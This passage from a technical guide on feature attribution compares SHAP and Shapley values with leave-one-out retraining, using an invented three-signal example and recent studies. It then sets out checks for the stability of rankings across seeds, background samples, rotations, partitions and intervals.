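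The plateau after the top 40 features is good evidence that the other 61 are dispensable once the model has those 40. It doesn't show that each of the 40 is necessary, because some may be interchangeable and a different set of 30 might do just as well. To test whether the count of past-tense verbs is necessary, the researchers would have to remove it, keep the other 100 features and retrain. Adding features in random order would show how much of the early rise in accuracy depends on the SHAP ranking. With 450 test sentences, the accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test could miss small gains after the top 40.

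Cleveland and Bearman also compared whole blocks by retraining. They added sentence embeddings from one of two pre-trained models, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (GUSE) or Sentence-BERT, and trained more models on each embedding alone.

| Inputs | Mean accuracy in cross-validation |
|---|---|
| Counts only | 91.1% |
| Counts and GUSE | 93.1% |
| Counts and Sentence-BERT | 91.7% |
| GUSE only | about 81% |
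| Sentence-BERT only | about 79% |

Removing the counts from either combined model lowers accuracy by about 12 points, while removing the embedding lowers it by 2.0 points for GUSE and 0.6 for Sentence-BERT. The counts-only accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across the five splits, so the losses from removing the embeddings may be noise. The loss from removing the counts is much too large to be noise, but it may be smaller on other text. About a fifth of the sentences came from templates, and sentences from the same template have nearly identical counts, which makes them easy to classify if the template appears in both the training and test data.

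## A worked test of a claim about three signals

An invented example shows how to test a claim such as "signals A and B drive the model, and C matters less". The task has four equally common classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. An analyst trains a separate model, including its encoders, on each combination of the three signals, then subtracts 0.25 from each model's accuracy on 500 test examples.

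| Signals in the model | Accuracy above chance (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.42 |
| A and C | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.55 |
| A, B and C | 0.57 |

A adds 0.40 when it enters first, 0.02 after B alone, 0.45 after C alone and 0.02 when it enters last. With the usual weights for three players, the Shapley values are

φ_A = 0.40/3 + 0.02/6 + 0.45/6 + 0.02/3 = 0.218

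φ_C = 0.10/3 + 0.15/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.15/3 = 0.133

B has the same value as A, and the three add up to 0.57. Other measures from the same eight numbers give a different ranking:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above chance alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.133 |
| Smallest contribution in any order | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out loss | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

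C has the lowest Shapley value but the highest leave-one-out loss. A and B each get most of their credit from orders in which they enter before the other, and leave-one-out ignores those orders. Removing A and B together gives a loss of 0.47, almost 12 times the sum of their separate losses, while removing A and C together gives a loss of 0.17, exactly the sum of theirs.

The interaction values also identify A and B as the overlapping pair. Their interaction is −0.38 without C and −0.43 with C, an average of −0.405. For A and C, the average is +0.025.

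The numbers support four statements about models trained by this procedure on this kind of data:

- C adds 0.15 to a model that already has A and B.
- A adds only 0.02 to a model that has B and C, and B adds only 0.02 to one that has A and C.
- A and B can replace each other almost completely, but a model with neither does much worse.
- Averaged over all orders of entry, A and B each add more accuracy than C.

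The results don't show that A and B are both dispensable, because only one of them is. They also don't show that A and B contain the same information, since the two signals could differ in many ways that don't matter for this task.

"C is less important" is true only if importance means the average over orders. C is the most important sensor for someone deciding which one of the three to stop buying. "C is necessary" also needs qualifying, because a model without C still reaches 0.42.

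The original claim that A and B drive the model is about one trained model, but the table compares retrained models. The model with all three signals might rely entirely on A and ignore B.

The loss of 0.02 for A may be noise. The full model's accuracy is 82% on 500 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.017. The analyst can say that A adds little to B and C, but not that it adds nothing. The loss of 0.15 for C is much too large to be this kind of noise.

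### Names and descriptions in ModelLens

*MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports both leave-one-out and Shapley results for a real system that recommends pre-trained models for a new dataset without running any of them on it. The system learned from 1.62 million public benchmark results. Its head is a small network that takes joined embeddings, including those of a model's identity, name and description and of the dataset's identity and description. The score is weighted Kendall's τ, which measures how well the predicted ranking of models matches the true one, with more weight on the top places. The full system scores 0.745 on datasets held out of training.

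The ablation measures how much τ drops when each of these five sources is missing, and each source's average contribution across subsets of the sources. The released code, *ModelLens*, includes configurations for ablating different kinds of information, which suggests that the researchers retrained the system for each ablation.

| Source | Leave-one-out drop | Shapley-style value |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | 0.049 | 0.075 |
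| Model name | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Model description | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Dataset description | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| Dataset identity | 0.021 | 0.020 |

Cai and colleagues interpret the comparison as evidence of redundancy between a model's name and its description. They argue that each contributes a lot on its own but less when the other is present, because both help identify the model.

This is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. In the invented example, A and B have Shapley values far above their leave-one-out losses. The model description has a smaller gap of this kind, and the name has none. The dataset description has the widest gap, which the redundancy explanation doesn't cover. The chart labels the Shapley-style values "relative contribution", so the two columns may be on different scales, but comparing ranks gives the same reason for doubt. The name falls from second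 by leave-one-out to fourth by Shapley-style value, whereas A and B rise in the example.

Even a wide gap would show only that a source adds less when it comes after all the others than it does on average, not which of the others it overlaps with. A better test is to remove the name and the description together. If each can replace the other, the drop should be well above 0.063, the sum of their separate drops.

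The differences may also be too small to interpret. Cai and colleagues trained with three random seeds but report one run, because the variation was small compared with the gaps between methods. Those gaps are at least 0.095 in their main comparison, but the leave-one-out drops for the name and the description differ by only 0.005.

### Other random seeds

Retraining with different seeds shows whether a ranking is specific to one training run. The analyst should retrain the encoders as well as the head, and compare blocks rather than single dimensions, because dimension 212 of one encoder has no fixed counterpart in another.

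*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs. It measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of shared features divided by the number that appeared on at least one list. The overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree ensembles but only 0.38 for a small neural network, so two runs of the network typically shared two or three of their top five features. Over all 47 features, a linear model had the most stable ranking, partly because many features with almost no credit kept changing places in the tree ensembles' rankings. A correlation over the full ranking can therefore misrepresent how stable the top features are.

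The test data should stay fixed while the seed changes. In an experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order across 50 models trained on the same data. When the test set varied too, 37% did.

If the models predict equally well but rank the signals differently, the analyst can describe each model but can't claim a general ranking. A likely cause is that A and B are interchangeable, so one run may rely on A and the next on B. In that case, the analyst should report the credit for A and B together.

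This check often takes the most compute. The invented table requires seven trained models, or 35 with five seeds. One training run of MODELLENS takes six to eight hours on one GPU, so training it on all 32 subsets of its five sources with three seeds would take 24 to 32 days. Checking only the full model's SHAP ranking would require one training run per seed.

### Other background data

SHAP rankings can change even when the model doesn't. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of retraining the model from the effect of the explainer's background sample. They changed the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then changed the background sample, which had 100 examples each time, with the model fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people each, while the background sample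 usually mattered more on two datasets of about 45,000 each.

One of the larger datasets covered loan repayment and had ten inputs. With a transformer model, two runs for the same borrower gave different most important inputs 43% of the time. The SHAP values changed little by the study's distance measure, but small changes can reorder inputs with similar values. An analyst publishing a ranking should therefore compare the ranks across runs as well as the values.

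If random samples from the same population give different rankings, they are too small to support the claim. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger samples made the values and rankings more stable. It recommends a pilot run with about 100 background examples to estimate how much computation is needed.

Using cluster centres instead of a random sample is a less reliable remedy. Hwang and colleagues found that cluster centres made repeated runs agree more closely, but on the loan data they gave values about three to eight times further from those calculated with the full background.

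Different rankings for different populations, such as all patients and older patients, are not a failure, but the analyst should say which population the background represents.

One run on the loan data, with 9,000 people and 1,024 coalitions, took about 24 hours on a GPU. Three blocks form eight coalitions, so a similar run on blocks would take about 11 minutes if time is proportional to the number of coalitions. The invented accuracy table doesn't need this check, because the retrained models have no missing inputs to fill in.

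### A rotated embedding

The axes of each block are partly arbitrary, so the analyst should apply a separate random rotation to each block, adjust the head to undo it, and run SHAP on the rotated dimensions.

After rotation, the predictions should change only by rounding error and the group Shapley values only by sampling error. If either changes by more, the code probably has a mistake. If the ranking of the blocks by summed absolute SHAP changes, the original ranking depended on the axes, and the analyst should publish group Shapley values instead.

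Ten rotations require ten SHAP runs and no training. TreeSHAP requires splits on single dimensions, so it no longer applies once a tree head has to undo a rotation. The analyst can use permutation sampling instead, which takes longer.

### Other partitions

The analyst should also recalculate the credits with other reasonable lists of signals. In the invented example, treating A and B as one signal gives them 0.445 together and C 0.125. This takes no new training, since the table already contains every value needed.

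Splitting a signal into several blocks can change the ranking. Suppose A and B each reach the model as two identical blocks, and the analyst treats each of the five blocks as a player. C adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.15 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.14. The other four blocks share the remaining 0.43 equally and get 0.1075 each, so C ranks highest.

If the ranking changes with the partition, the analyst should publish it only with the list of players, and preferably show the alternatives. C's leave-one-out loss is 0.15 in all three versions, because dividing or merging the other signals doesn't affect the result when only C is missing. Splitting a signal into parts that aren't copies takes more computation, since each extra player doubles the number of coalitions.

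An input can be split by accident, as when occupation reaches the model as many yes-or-no columns. Applying SHAP to the columns would divide the credit for occupation among them and could create people with several occupations at once. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by treating the original inputs as the players.

### Intervals around the values

The simplest way to get an interval is to resample the test examples. The analyst draws 500 of them with replacement, recalculates the table and the Shapley values, and repeats this a thousand times. This takes almost no computing if the predictions are already stored. The most useful interval is for the difference between two signals. If that interval includes zero, the data don't support ranking one signal above the other.

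This interval reflects only variation from the choice of test examples. To include variation from training, the analyst must also retrain the models, preferably on resampled data. *RoSHAP* (2026) estimates the distribution of SHAP scores from random draws with replacement (bootstrap resamples). It shows that under mild conditions the aggregated score is approximately normal, which reduces the computation needed.

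Conformal Shapley intervals give estimated upper and lower limits for how much each signal reduces the loss on an individual case. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, train one model per combination of signals on half of the data. On the other half, they calculate each signal's reduction in loss for each case, averaged over the combinations with the Shapley weights. They then estimate the limits as a function of the case's features.

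The resulting interval is meant to contain the signal's Shapley value on a new case whose outcome is unknown. For a 90% target, it should do so at least 90% of the time, minus an error term from smoothing the limits. This guarantee holds on average over groups of cases weighted by their features, not for each individual case.

Each interval is for a signal's value in a new case, so it doesn't show how precisely the analyst knows the signal's average value. If signal C helps greatly in 15% of cases and not at all in the rest, its interval may include zero even though its average benefit is well established. The intervals also don't include variation between training seeds, because the method trains each model once.

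The method's main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. Chandy and colleagues applied it to 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, using 175 for training and 175 for calibration. With a 90% coverage target and up to three selected signals, the limits fall at the 1.7th and 98.3rd percentiles, so only about three of the 175 calibration cases would fall beyond each limit. The paper's main experiments test how well models predict with the selected signals, so the evidence for the coverage is mostly theoretical.

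The paper also reports p-values for whether a signal helps in particular subgroups, some of them below 10⁻¹⁴. These probably overstate the evidence, because the test treats values from one fitted curve as independent measurements and ignores the uncertainty in the curve and the models.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The trained head uses this signal | The output changes when background values replace the signal's block |
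| This signal moves the output more than that one | Group Shapley values for a stated list of signals, with an interval for the difference |
| This dimension represents a named property | A better match than rotated dimensions give, and a matching dimension in retrained encoders |
| This signal can predict the outcome alone | Held-out accuracy of a model trained only on this signal |
| This signal is redundant | Almost no loss after removal and retraining, with a narrow interval |
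| These two signals can replace each other | A small loss without either one and a large loss without both |
| The trained model needs this signal | A loss of held-out accuracy when the signal is masked and the model stays fixed |
| The task needs this signal | A loss that remains after retraining the encoders and the head, over several seeds |
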